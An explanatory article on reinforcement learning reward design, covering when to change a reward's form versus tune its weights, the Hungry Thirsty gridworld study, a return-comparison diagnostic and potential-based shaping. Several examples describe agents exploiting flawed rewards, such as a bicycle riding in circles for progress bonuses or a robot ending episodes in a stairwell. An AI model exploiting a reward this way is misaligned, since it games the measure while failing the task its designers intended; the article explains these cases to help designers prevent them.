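# When to Change a Reward Function's Form Rather Than Tune Its Parameters in Reinforcement Learning

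## What a reward function's form is, and what its parameters are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Researchers have used it to beat the best human player at Go, fly stratospheric balloons and train language models. The program acts, receives a number after each step, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function, and a person often writes it by hand.

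The designer of a reward function can easily get it wrong. Training pushes an agent towards the behaviour that earns the most reward, which may not be the behaviour anyone wanted, and the difference may show only after training. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes the usual remedy as manual trial and error, which is slow and costly because each attempt requires training an agent again. When a run ends badly, the designer can keep the structure of the reward and adjust the numbers in it, or change the structure. Adjusting the numbers is the smaller edit, but if no numbers would work, every training run spent looking for them is wasted.

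### A robot in a corridor

The agent is the learner, in this example a delivery robot in a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5. It starts in cell 1 with a parcel. The customer's door is cell 5, and cell 0 is an open stairwell. The state is the agent's situation at a given moment, here its cell and the number of steps it has left. An action is something the agent can do in a state, here stepping left, stepping right or staying put. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always step right". An episode is one run of the task, which ends when the robot reaches the door, falls down the stairs or uses up 100 steps.

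Say the reward is 10 on the step that delivers the parcel and 0 on every other step. What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A robot that always steps right delivers on its fourth step. With γ = 0.9, its return is 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. If it delivers on the tenth step instead, the return drops to 3.87. As a rule of thumb, Roy puts the number of steps that matter at about 1/(1 − γ), or 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return ("expected" because most tasks involve chance). From here on, γ = 1, so returns are plain sums of rewards.

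### Weights, and what they multiply

Few real rewards have a single ingredient. A self-driving car should reach its destination, obey traffic law and avoid obstacles, and the reward has to fit all of that into one number. Most reward functions, as Roy observes, do it by weighing distinct elements against each other and adding them up:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Each f is a measured quantity, and each w is a fixed number, its weight. For the robot, f₁ could be 1 on the step that delivers the parcel and 0 otherwise, and f₂ could be the energy used on each step. The weights act as exchange rates between these quantities, so with w₁ = 10 and w₂ = −1, one delivery is worth ten units of energy.

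The reward parameters are the w's and any other adjustable numbers in the formula, such as the size of a penalty or the threshold at which it starts. Tuning means changing these numbers. The discount factor is also adjustable, but it is part of the return, not the reward. *RF-Agent* (2026), a system in which a language model writes reward code, includes an example of pure tuning. In one prompt, the model receives the current reward and the training results, with instructions to identify the parameters and change their settings to get a higher task score.

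The form is the rest of the reward function: which quantities it measures, what reference point it measures them against, and how it combines them. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) separates form from parameters in much the same way. In its procedure, the designer first chooses the terms, combines them in a weighted sum, and only then fits the weights by asking a person which of two outcomes is better. The paper's driving example turns the objective of avoiding collisions into a measurement of peak acceleration or jerk. This is a decision about form, and changing the weights cannot undo its consequences. A car that scrapes slowly along a wall never accelerates hard, so raising the weight on peak acceleration will not make the reward penalize the scrape.

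Designers change a reward's form in four main ways. They reshape it by adding or rewriting terms to reward intermediate steps, so that the agent has something to learn from before it first succeeds. They measure against a baseline, either by subtracting a reference value from what the agent achieved or by comparing the state it leaves behind with a reference state. They constrain an unwanted quantity by taking it out of the sum and setting a limit on it. And they combine terms by means other than addition, multiplying them so that the agent is rewarded only if every factor is present, gating a term so that it applies only under some condition, or saturating a term so that it levels off. *GRADE* (2025), a method that learns how to weight several predicted scores, gates a reward term that favours sensibly proportioned weights. The term applies only when the sum of the primary rewards is already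 positive, so a bad candidate gets no reward for having well-proportioned weights.

### Degenerate policies and the task metric

If the robot's energy penalty rises from 1 to 3 per move, delivering the parcel in four moves gives a return of 10 − 12 = −2. Standing still gives a return of 0, so the optimal policy is never to move.

This is a degenerate policy, one that scores well or safely under the training reward while failing the task. Never acting is the simplest kind, and tuning fixes it here because any penalty below 2.5 makes delivery worthwhile again. The range of workable weights can be wide. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), a study of simulated arm movements, varied the weight on distance to the target over three orders of magnitude and found hardly any difference, as long as the reward had no effort penalty. When the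 reward included one, weighting it too heavily led to task failure, and the threshold depended on the model of effort.

Another variety is looping for bonuses. If the robot earns a point for each step towards the door and loses nothing for stepping back, it can shuttle between two cells and collect 50 points in an episode where prompt delivery would earn 14. The third is ending the episode early. If the robot loses 5 points for every step in the corridor, delivery returns 10 − 20 = −10, while a single step into the stairwell ends the episode with a return of −5.

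The return would not have revealed the problem in any of these cases, because the degenerate policy scores well on it. The designer needs a task metric, a measure of success kept separate from the training reward, which for the robot could be the share of parcels delivered. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) shows how easily a plausible substitute for such a metric can mislead. Its agents learned from a reward that an algorithm had inferred from demonstrations. In GoToDoor, an environment where an episode can end in several ways, always-negative rewards produced shorter episodes than the study's "neutral" rewards did, which could be mistaken for efficiency. They also produced a lower success rate, because some of those short episodes ended without the agent completing the task.

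### Scaling and shifting a reward

Some changes to a reward do not affect the best policy, such as multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant. Every return is multiplied by the same factor, so the ranking of policies stays the same. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves this using the linearity of expectation and the fact that rescaling a list of numbers by a positive factor does not change which one is largest. Weights of 10 and −1 therefore set the robot the same task as weights of 1,000 and −100. Shi and Knox conclude that only the direction of the weight vector matters, so a reward with k weights has k − 1 degrees of freedom.

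The factor has to apply to the whole reward, because doubling one weight alone changes the exchange rate, which is ordinary tuning. The result concerns the best policy, not how quickly or reliably an algorithm finds it. Some algorithms add a bonus for keeping the agent's choices varied. Roy notes that the scale of the reward matters for these algorithms because it determines how much the bonus counts.

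The effect of adding a constant c to the reward on every step depends on the task. If all episodes last T steps, every return rises by cT and the ranking of policies again stays the same. The ranking also stays the same in a discounted task that never ends. The blog post *Optimal value function of shifted rewards* (2020) shows that every value in such a task rises by c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ), whatever the agent does.

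The corridor is different because the robot can end the episode, so it partly controls how many times it collects the constant. Here are the returns with the original reward (10 for delivery, no energy charge) and with each of three constants added to it.

| What the robot does | No constant | +1 per step | −1 per step | −5 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers on step 4 | 10 | 14 | 6 | −10 |
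| Delivers on step 100 | 10 | 110 | −90 | −490 |
| Stands still for 100 steps | 0 | 100 | −100 | −500 |
| Steps into the stairwell at once | 0 | 1 | −1 | −5 |

Without discounting or a constant reward per step, the robot earns no more for delivering early than for delivering late. A bonus of 1 per step makes it wait until the last possible moment. A penalty of 1 per step makes it hurry, which is probably what the customer wants. If the penalty exceeds 10/3, the stairwell becomes the better exit.

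The effect of the bonus also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 per step does no harm in this corridor, because even an endless stream of 1s is worth only 10. Prompt delivery returns 10.73 and last-minute delivery returns 10.00. With γ = 0.99, the stream is worth up to 100, and last-minute delivery returns 67.1, compared with 13.6 for prompt delivery.

The algebra fails here because the program doesn't add c to every reward. In theory, a finished episode continues forever in a final state where the reward is 0, and c should be added to those zeros too, but a program that stops at the end of the episode leaves them out. If the robot received its bonus for all 100 steps, including the ones after delivery, its total reward would be 110 whether it delivered early or late.

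*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, isolates the effect in an environment with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. In one version every reward is +1, so the best policy is to keep alternating, and in the other every reward is −1, so the best policy is to end the episode immediately. An algorithm biased towards ending episodes early will do well on the second version without having learned anything, so DERAIL includes both.

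Researchers who know that a reward's sign can matter when episodes vary in length choose it deliberately. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) used negative rewards for a landing task, where the end of an episode generally means success, and positive rewards for two tasks of fixed length, where the choice was arbitrary. Rewards learned from people's preferences can introduce the same problem unnoticed. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a learned function that fits the preference data equally well whatever constant is added to it. If that function is used as a reward in tasks of varying length, the arbitrary constant can determine which policies are optimal.

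A constant can also be useful if it is the right size. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained a simulated two-legged walker with a survival bonus of 0, 1 or 5, given for every step on which the walker had not fallen over. The researchers tested all the policies without the bonus to keep the comparison fair, and a bonus of 1 did clearly best. With no bonus, the agent had too much trouble discovering a basic gait. With too large a bonus, the algorithm exploited it and neglected the other reward terms. Tuning could therefore solve this problem, and the best value was already the environment's default.

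### Where tuning stops

The line between form and parameters is partly a convention. A weight of zero removes a term, so adding an energy penalty to a reward could be described as changing that penalty's weight from 0 to −1. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) goes further by having a program build rewards from a fixed set of scoring functions, choosing both the weights and the arithmetic operators that join them. Several simpler rewards, such as one that scores only the final outcome, are then points in the space it searches. Non-linear combinations can also be written as weighted sums. Shi and Knox defend weighted sums partly on the ground that any non-linearity can go into the measured quantities. For example, if the product of two quantities is defined as a new f, a reward that uses the product is still a weighted sum.

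In most cases, a change to a reward function is a change of form if no setting of its existing parameters could produce it. Halving the robot's energy penalty is tuning, and so is setting it to zero. Adding a per-step penalty to a reward that has only a delivery term is a small change of form, because no weight on delivery can produce a nonzero reward on steps where nothing is delivered.

Under this rule, a product differs in form from a weighted sum, because no choice of weights makes the two equal in every case. Suppose the robot should earn 1 if the parcel arrives undamaged and 0 otherwise. This reward is the product of "arrived" and "undamaged", each worth 1 or 0. In a weighted sum of the two, the weight on "arrived" must be 0 because a parcel that arrives broken earns 0, and the weight on "undamaged" must be 0 because an undamaged parcel still in the corridor earns 0. The sum then gives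 0 for a parcel that arrives undamaged, when it should give 1.

That still does not prove the designer needs the product. With both weights at 1, the sum is also highest when the parcel arrives undamaged, so the two rewards may well lead to the same policy if the robot can manage that reliably. They give different rewards for partial success, which matters when full success is difficult or takes many resources. The rule identifies a change of form, but it takes analysis or an experiment to find out whether tuning could have produced the wanted behaviour anyway.

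*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used a language model to write rewards for a racing game. Nearly all of them, including those that trained poor drivers, could reach near-perfect correlation with a successful reward once the researchers adjusted the weights. The researchers then took the final rewards from two unsuccessful runs out of ten, tuned their weights the same way and trained again. Performance improved in one case, but tuning was not enough in the other. Two runs are thin evidence, but a designer looking only at the correlations would have expected both to work.

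## Telling a faulty reward from a failed learner in a gridworld study

A bad policy does not prove that the reward is bad, because the same reward may favour a much better policy that the learning algorithm never found. In that case, a designer who rewrites the reward is changing the wrong part. In most tasks it is hard to be sure which has happened, because nobody knows the best policy for a given reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) used a task small enough to compute that policy.

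### Food, water and four numbers

The task, called Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 grid with some walls. Food is in one corner and water in another, both chosen at random for each new agent. An episode lasts 200 steps. On each step the agent moves one cell, eats or drinks. It can eat only at the food, and only if it is not thirsty. Thirst returns with probability 0.1 on every step, and only drinking at the water removes it. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step.

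The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until thirst returns and walks back to the water. The reward has four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, written [a, b, c, d]:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

The setting [0, 0, 1, 1] reproduces the task metric exactly, so the reward function's form is adequate, and any faulty reward in this study can be fixed by tuning its parameters.

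### Good rewards under one setting, poor under another

Booth and colleagues gave each of the four numbers one of nine values between −1 and 1, discarded rewards that obviously favoured sitting at the water, and kept 5,196. They trained ten agents on each reward with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. They then ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent without hunger over all 2,000 training episodes. They did this for discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, and for two learning rates (how far each new experience moves the estimates).

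The rankings barely agreed, with Kendall's tau between 0.04 and 0.12 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). Ignoring ties, two settings put a random pair of rewards in the same order 52% to 56% of the time, while 50% would be expected by chance. The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] did well with a discount factor of 0.8 and badly with 0.99. In 1,000 further trials, it averaged between 86,653 and 101,922 steps without hunger out of 400,000 at 0.8, and between 4,965 and 20,234 at 0.99.

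Comparing algorithms took longer because a single agent with a neural network took 3 to 11 minutes to train, so the researchers used only 107 rewards, all written by people in the user study described below. They compared Q-learning with three deep learning algorithms. Tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. It was highest for PPO and A2C, which also had the same best reward, the plain task metric [0, 0, 1, 1].

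Booth and colleagues call this reward overfitting, which occurs when a reward beats some alternative under one learning set-up but loses to it across a wider range of set-ups. The low correlations have more than one cause. A new discount factor can change which policy is best, so a reward that was right at 0.8 may be wrong at 0.99. A new learning rate cannot change which policy is best, yet the rankings for the two learning rates had a tau of only 0.11. That disagreement must come from the learning process, including some noise from training only ten agents per reward. The score also covers the whole of training, so it depends on how fast the agent learns as well as how good its final policy is. A designer who drops a reward after one poor run could easily be discarding a sound one.

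### How practitioners wrote their rewards

Trial and error of this kind is normal. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used it for their most recent reward. They also cite a survey of driving research in which every paper used it too.

They also watched 30 people, who each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty. Participants counted as experts if they had used reinforcement learning in research or passed an in-depth course on it, and most were PhD students or advanced undergraduates. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and 97% of them added guidance to the plain task metric, although every algorithm on offer could learn without that guidance.

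The researchers checked the submitted rewards with value iteration, which computes the best policy from the rules of the environment and so doesn't depend on the learner. With food and water in adjacent corners, the best policy under 25 of the 30 rewards also did the task as well as possible. With food and water in opposite corners, that was true of only 14, so the other 16 participants (53%) had written a reward whose best policy was not the best one for the task.

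The study also reports that 68% of participants overfitted their reward, or 15 of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layout. The threshold for overfitting was low. One of a participant's earlier rewards had to beat the final choice by 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, or 4 steps per 200-step episode, under any one of three standard algorithms. Some gaps were far larger. One participant gave up a reward that scored 138,092 with the DDQN algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031.

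Most of the invalid rewards came from the same misunderstanding. Of the participants, 83% rated each state by how good it was to be in, while only 30% mentioned rewards adding up over time. One participant chose [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], reasoning that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, that being both is worst, and that avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger. Under this reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though every number looks sensible.

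Adding up the rewards for a whole trip shows the problem. Suppose the food is 9 steps from the water, the longest distance on the small grid, and the agent luckily reaches the food before thirst returns. It eats for ten steps, becomes thirsty and walks back.

| Behaviour | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eat | 10 | 1 | 10.0 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1 | −9.0 |
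| Drink | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Whole trip** | **29** | | **4.0** |
| **Stay at the water and drink** | **29** | **0.3** | **8.7** |

Most trips go worse than this, because the chance of walking 9 steps without becoming thirsty is 39%. Under [0, 0, 1, 1], the same trip would earn 10 and staying at the water would earn nothing.

Knowing about the trap did not always prevent it. Another participant remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, then submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state. It worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but when they were in opposite corners, the best policy was to stay hungry.

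### The return-comparison test

The same arithmetic can diagnose a failed run in tasks far too large for value iteration.

1. Obtain an example of the intended behaviour, from a human demonstration or a hand-written controller, and confirm with the task metric that it succeeds.
2. Record the learned policy from the same starting situations.
3. Compute the return of both under the training reward, using the discount factor and time limit from training. If the task involves chance, average over many episodes.
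4. Compare the two returns.

If the intended behaviour scores higher than the degenerate one, the learner has failed to find a better policy that was available under this reward, so the first things to try are more exploration, a different training schedule or longer training. If the degenerate behaviour scores higher, the reward is at fault, and a more capable learner would only get better at the degenerate behaviour.

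*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a teaching tool for undergraduates, can produce either a failed learner or a faulty reward by changing one number, the reward for entering a pit. An agent on a 5 × 5 grid earns 10 at a goal 8 steps away and loses 0.1 on every other step. Two pits, each 4 steps away, end the episode with a penalty. If a student changes the pit reward to +5, the agent starts entering pits because it has explored too little, even though reaching the goal still gives a higher return. At +20, a pit gives the higher return, so the agent is right to enter it and the fault is in the reward.

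| Pit reward | Discount factor | Return at the goal | Return in the pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 0.95 | 6.38 | 4.00 |
| +20 | 0.95 | 6.38 | 16.86 |
| +8 | 0.95 | 6.38 | 6.57 |
| +8 | 1 | 9.30 | 7.70 |

The test's main advantage is that it requires no training. *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (2025) reports that trying a single reward function in simulations of human muscles and joints takes 12 to 72 hours on a modern workstation.

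Step 3 must use the reward the learner actually received, which may differ from the one in the design document. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) plants faults in agents to test whether explanation tools help people repair them. In one, a treasure-hunting agent learns from clipped rewards, so large and small treasures give it the same reward. If the designer used the original reward for the comparison, a trip to the large treasure could score higher than the agent's learned behavior, and the designer would wrongly blame the learner. Another fault cuts the reward for the large treasure from 10 to 1.5, which makes it sensible to stay beside the small ones.

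Some recent tools apply the same idea before training. One automated method covered in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) keeps old runs and checks that each candidate reward ranks the successful ones above the failures. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 11 practitioners chose between rewards for Hungry Thirsty with the help of a score for how closely a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. The follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), includes a study of 11 practitioners who tuned the weights themselves in a more complex environment.

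### Where the test can mislead

This comparison can show that a reward is faulty, but not that it is sound. If a degenerate policy outscores the best possible version of the intended behaviour, the intended behaviour cannot be optimal under that reward. If the intended behaviour scores higher, the learned policy is not optimal, but some third policy might beat both. Longer training could then replace one degenerate policy with another. A clumsy demonstration of the intended behaviour can also score lower than a degenerate policy even when the reward is good.

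If there is no example, perhaps because nobody knows how to do the task, the designer can still compare the training reward with the task metric. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a system that trains robots on progress scores that a model assigns from video, sorts failures this way. High scores with little true success indicate that the policy is exploiting the reward. When both are low, the scores may have been too flat or noisy to learn from. The comparison depends on knowing what counts as a high score. The delivery robot that stepped into the stairwell had a return of −5, which looks poor but was the highest available.

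The discount factor can change which policy earns the higher return, as the last two rows of the gridworld table show. With a pit reward of 8, going to the pit earns more at a discount factor of 0.95, but going to the goal earns more without discounting. The test should use the discount factor from training, because the learner was maximising return at that value, but a small change in the discount factor can reverse a narrow difference. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, measure this margin with the subjective discount, which is the lowest value to which the designer can reduce the environment's discount factor while the intended policy remains optimal under the reward.

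A reward can also pass the test and still be hard to learn from. Sowerby and colleagues generated about 10 million random rewards for a small grid with a goal and a lava pit. The intended policy was the best one under only about 5,000 of them, and Q-learning learned it at widely different speeds even with those. Adjusting the three numbers in the grid's usual reward raised the number of correct choices in 100,000 steps from 83,666 to 88,364. In a 60-cell corridor, an agent that lost a point for every step learned faster than one that gained a point at the goal, although both rewards have the same best policy. So changing the reward can help a failed learner even if the existing reward already describes the task correctly.

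Finally, the test can show that a reward is faulty, but not whether the fault is in its form or its parameters. The reward that kept the agent at the water failed the test, but four different numbers would have fixed it without a change of form.

### Remedies that leave the final reward unchanged

A penalty can stop an agent from exploring before it finds a reward that outweighs the penalty. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in a simulated two-legged walker on an obstacle course. The walker was rewarded for moving forward and penalized for falling. At first its random movements were far more likely to make it fall than walk, so it learned to stand still.

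Their diagnostic tool is value decomposition. An ordinary agent of this type estimates a single expected return for each action. If the reward is a weighted sum, the expected return is the same weighted sum of one expected return per component:

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + wₖQₖ(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards. The agent learns each Qᵢ separately, so the researchers can calculate a component's influence, roughly how much the agent's preferred action would shift if that component were removed. Early in training, the falling penalty had much more influence than the forward reward, and the agent predicted almost no forward progress.

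MacGlashan and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 1 during training, ending with the original reward. Over ten trials, agents trained on this schedule made significantly more forward progress in the first 200,000 updates than agents with a constant weight. The algorithm eventually learned good policies without the schedule too, which suggests that the original reward had never favoured standing still.

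The same tool also revealed a fault unrelated to the weights. In a lunar landing task, the agent's predictions for the landing reward went flat near the end of each episode. The simulator gave the reward many steps after touchdown, and nothing the agent could observe changed during the wait. Adding a timer to its observations raised the correlation between predicted and actual landing returns from 0.52 to 0.996. The separate estimates describe only the current policy, so a designer cannot use them to predict what the agent would do after retraining with different weights.

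A reward curriculum goes further by removing the awkward terms at first. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, train on a base reward for the task alone, then switch to the full reward, base + w × auxiliary. The program switches when the policy has done well enough, for 20 steps in a row, at choosing actions that the agent's own value estimates rate highly. It stores both rewards for every step so that old experience remains usable after the switch.

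They tested this on 15 simulated control tasks, with an auxiliary penalty for large movements at weights of 0.5 and 1. With two standard algorithms and four runs per setting, the curriculum matched or beat training on the full reward in almost every case. On some tasks, including a running walker, agents given ordinary training never learned the task and got most of their score by keeping their movements small. The researchers evaluated agents trained at a weight of 0.5 with that same weight, so these results are a return comparison. Where the curriculum's policy scored higher, the full reward already favoured a better policy than the one ordinary training found.

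A simulated mobile robot gave a similar result. It had to reach a goal while keeping to a reference speed, staying near a planned path and driving smoothly. Across eight auxiliary weights from 0 to 1, the curriculum helped most at the high weights, and one version kept a high success rate at all eight. The auxiliary scores were about the same with and without the curriculum, so the gain came from doing the task better. The first stage helped mainly through the network it trained. On the three control tasks examined more closely, resetting the network's weights at the switch between stages hurt performance badly, while deleting the stored experience made little difference. On the robot, deleting the experience also hurt. Phasing in the auxiliary terms was no better than switching at once.

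The evidence for curricula is mixed. Freitag and colleagues cite a 2024 study of autonomous trucks that found a three-stage curriculum largely ineffective. In their own experiments, a curriculum added little on tasks such as balancing a pole, where good performance already involves small movements. It also made no difference on tasks that the agent could not learn from the base reward alone.

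## Progress bonuses and the bicycle that rode in circles

Designers hold reward terms back in a curriculum, but more often they add one, such as a small bonus for every step in the right direction. This added term is called a shaping reward, and it guides learning without defining the task. However, the agent maximises the task reward plus the bonus, and sometimes it can collect more reward from the bonus alone than from reaching the goal.

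Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Klassen's university lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) quotes their account of what went wrong. In the first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned the bonus on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

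Randløv and Alstrøm went on to solve the combined problem of balancing and steering. A year later, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced several well-known failures of shaping to the form of the bonus and gave a form that avoids them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the same problem in a hypothetical soccer agent that is rewarded for touching the ball. The agent might learn to touch the ball, lose contact and touch it again, without trying to win the game.

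### How small the bonus has to be

Suppose the bicycle starts ten steps from the goal, and reaching it gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Each step closer earns a bonus w, and a step away has no penalty. A four-step circle takes the bicycle two steps closer and two steps back, so it earns 2w per lap. The table compares riding straight to the goal with circling forever.

| Discount factor | Straight to the goal | Circling forever | Circling wins if w exceeds |
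|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.14 + 9.56w | 50.5w | 0.22 |
| 0.999 | 9.91 + 9.96w | 500.5w | 0.020 |
| 0.9999 | 9.99 + 10.00w | 5,000.5w | 0.0020 |

(A bicycle that first rides nine steps towards the goal and circles there does slightly better, which lowers the first threshold to about 0.21.)

A designer who tries a few values at a discount factor of 0.99 might settle on w = 0.1. Riding to the goal then returns 10.09 and circling returns 5.05, so the reward seems fine. If someone later raises the discount factor to 0.999, perhaps because the routes have become longer, riding to the goal returns 10.91 and circling returns 50.05. The smaller weight made circling the worse choice only at the original discount factor. Without discounting, no positive bonus is safe if the episode leaves time for an extra lap, because the bicycle can circle first and still collect the goal reward. Raising the goal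 reward doesn't help much either, because a goal worth 100 raises each threshold tenfold, but a discount factor closer to 1 lowers it again.

Tuning works better if the reward also includes a penalty for each time step. In an example from Klassen, every step incurs a penalty of 1, a step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. One step forward and one step back yields (3 − 1) − 1 = 1, so the agent can accumulate reward forever by repeating the round trip. Any bonus below 2 would make the round trip a loss, however long the episode. But a time penalty can also give the agent an incentive to end the episode early, as the example of the delivery robot in the stairwell showed.

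### Potential-based shaping

The repair by Ng and colleagues starts by assigning a number to every state, its potential Φ(s), which is usually higher for states nearer the goal. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent earns a bonus when it climbs to a higher potential and, apart from the discounting, gives it back when it comes down. To see why this is safe, take any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

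[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the one in the third, and so on. Mathematicians call this telescoping. After T steps, only two terms remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to nothing, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In an episode that ends, it is zero if the final state has a potential of zero. The shaped return is therefore

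G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

The agent's choices do not affect s₀, so every policy's return from a given start shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change. The shift is the same for every sequence of states from that start, so expected returns also shift by that amount when the task involves chance. Klassen adds that near-optimal policies remain near-optimal, since the difference between any two policies' returns stays the same.

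For the bicycle, a natural choice is Φ = −w × distance, which is −10w at the start and 0 at the goal. Here is one lap with a discount factor of 0.99.

| Step | Distance to the goal | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 → 9 | 1.09w |
| 2 | 9 → 8 | 1.08w |
| 3 | 8 → 9 | −0.91w |
| 4 | 9 → 10 | −0.90w |

The lap still earns 0.39w after discounting, but this doesn't bring back the old fault, because an endless series of laps earns 10w in total, the same shaping reward as riding straight to the goal. Reaching the goal adds 9.14, so the direct route wins by that amount whatever the value of w. A loop may generate shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its total return by looping. Bahrpeyma (2026) makes the same correction to a common description of the theorem in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

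The discount factor in the formula has to match the one in the return. If the bonus is Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, the agent effectively receives an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′) on every step, and the total extra reward depends on its route.

The new form still has a weight w to tune, but a bad value can at worst slow learning, whereas under the old bonus it could make circling the best policy.

### Whether other forms are unsafe

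Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a shaping reward does not have the potential-based form, it makes a worse policy look best in some environment, though not necessarily in every one. The reason is easiest to see without discounting. If the total bonus along every route depends only on where the route starts and ends, the bonuses can be written as differences in potential. Any other scheme pays different totals for some pair of routes between the same two states. In an environment where the original reward is nearly the same for both routes, the bonus can make the worse one score higher.

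Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular environment, as the one-sided bonus of 0.1 was for the bicycle at a discount factor of 0.99. The potential-based form is guaranteed to be harmless even if the designer does not know how the environment works, which is often the case.

A bonus given only once for reaching a milestone is an intermediate case. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a paper on rewards written by language models, notes that such a bonus cannot build up through repetition but can still change which route scores best. For example, an agent might take a detour to collect it. The paper's generated rewards also include terms such as penalties for stagnation, and it claims no guarantee for them.

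Researchers have found safe exceptions by making further assumptions, mostly for novelty bonuses. These bonuses reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states, but they can change which policy is best. Bahrpeyma describes a 2024 method by Forbes and colleagues that subtracts each bonus by the end of the episode. Their 2025 method, ADOPS, instead uses the agent's estimates of expected return to correct the bonus so that inferior actions stay inferior. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game that requires long exploration, ADOPS kept the benefit of novelty bonuses, while earlier corrections did no better than exploration without shaping. ADOPS's guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy.

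### Choosing the potential

The theorem allows any potential, including a useless one. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, which gives the return that the best policy would earn from each state. At distance d from the goal, the bicycle's optimal value is 10 × 0.99^(d − 1). With this potential, every step towards the goal earns exactly 0, including the last one. Within ten steps of the goal, any step away earns between −0.20 and −0.18, so the agent can tell a good step from a bad one by looking only one step ahead.

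A designer who knew the optimal values would not need to train anything, but a rough estimate of them can be good enough to use as a potential. In the grid experiments that Klassen presents from Ng and colleagues, each step gives a reward of −1, and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 or in a random direction otherwise. Ng and colleagues used −distance/0.8 as a potential, assuming that each attempted step makes about 0.8 units of progress, and also tried half that value. In another grid, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order before reaching the goal, and the potential was roughly the negative of the estimated total steps multiplied by the fraction of the job left.

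Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed how this guidance works in Q-learning with a table of estimates. Imagine two learners with the same experiences. One receives shaping rewards, and the other receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimate for every action in state s. When either learner takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, it corrects its estimate in proportion to the same error:

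r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

Here Q is the first learner's estimates. The first learner gets the two potentials from its reward, while the second gets them from its starting estimates. Their estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Both learners therefore make the same choices under any rule that chooses actions by comparing estimates, including the most common rules.

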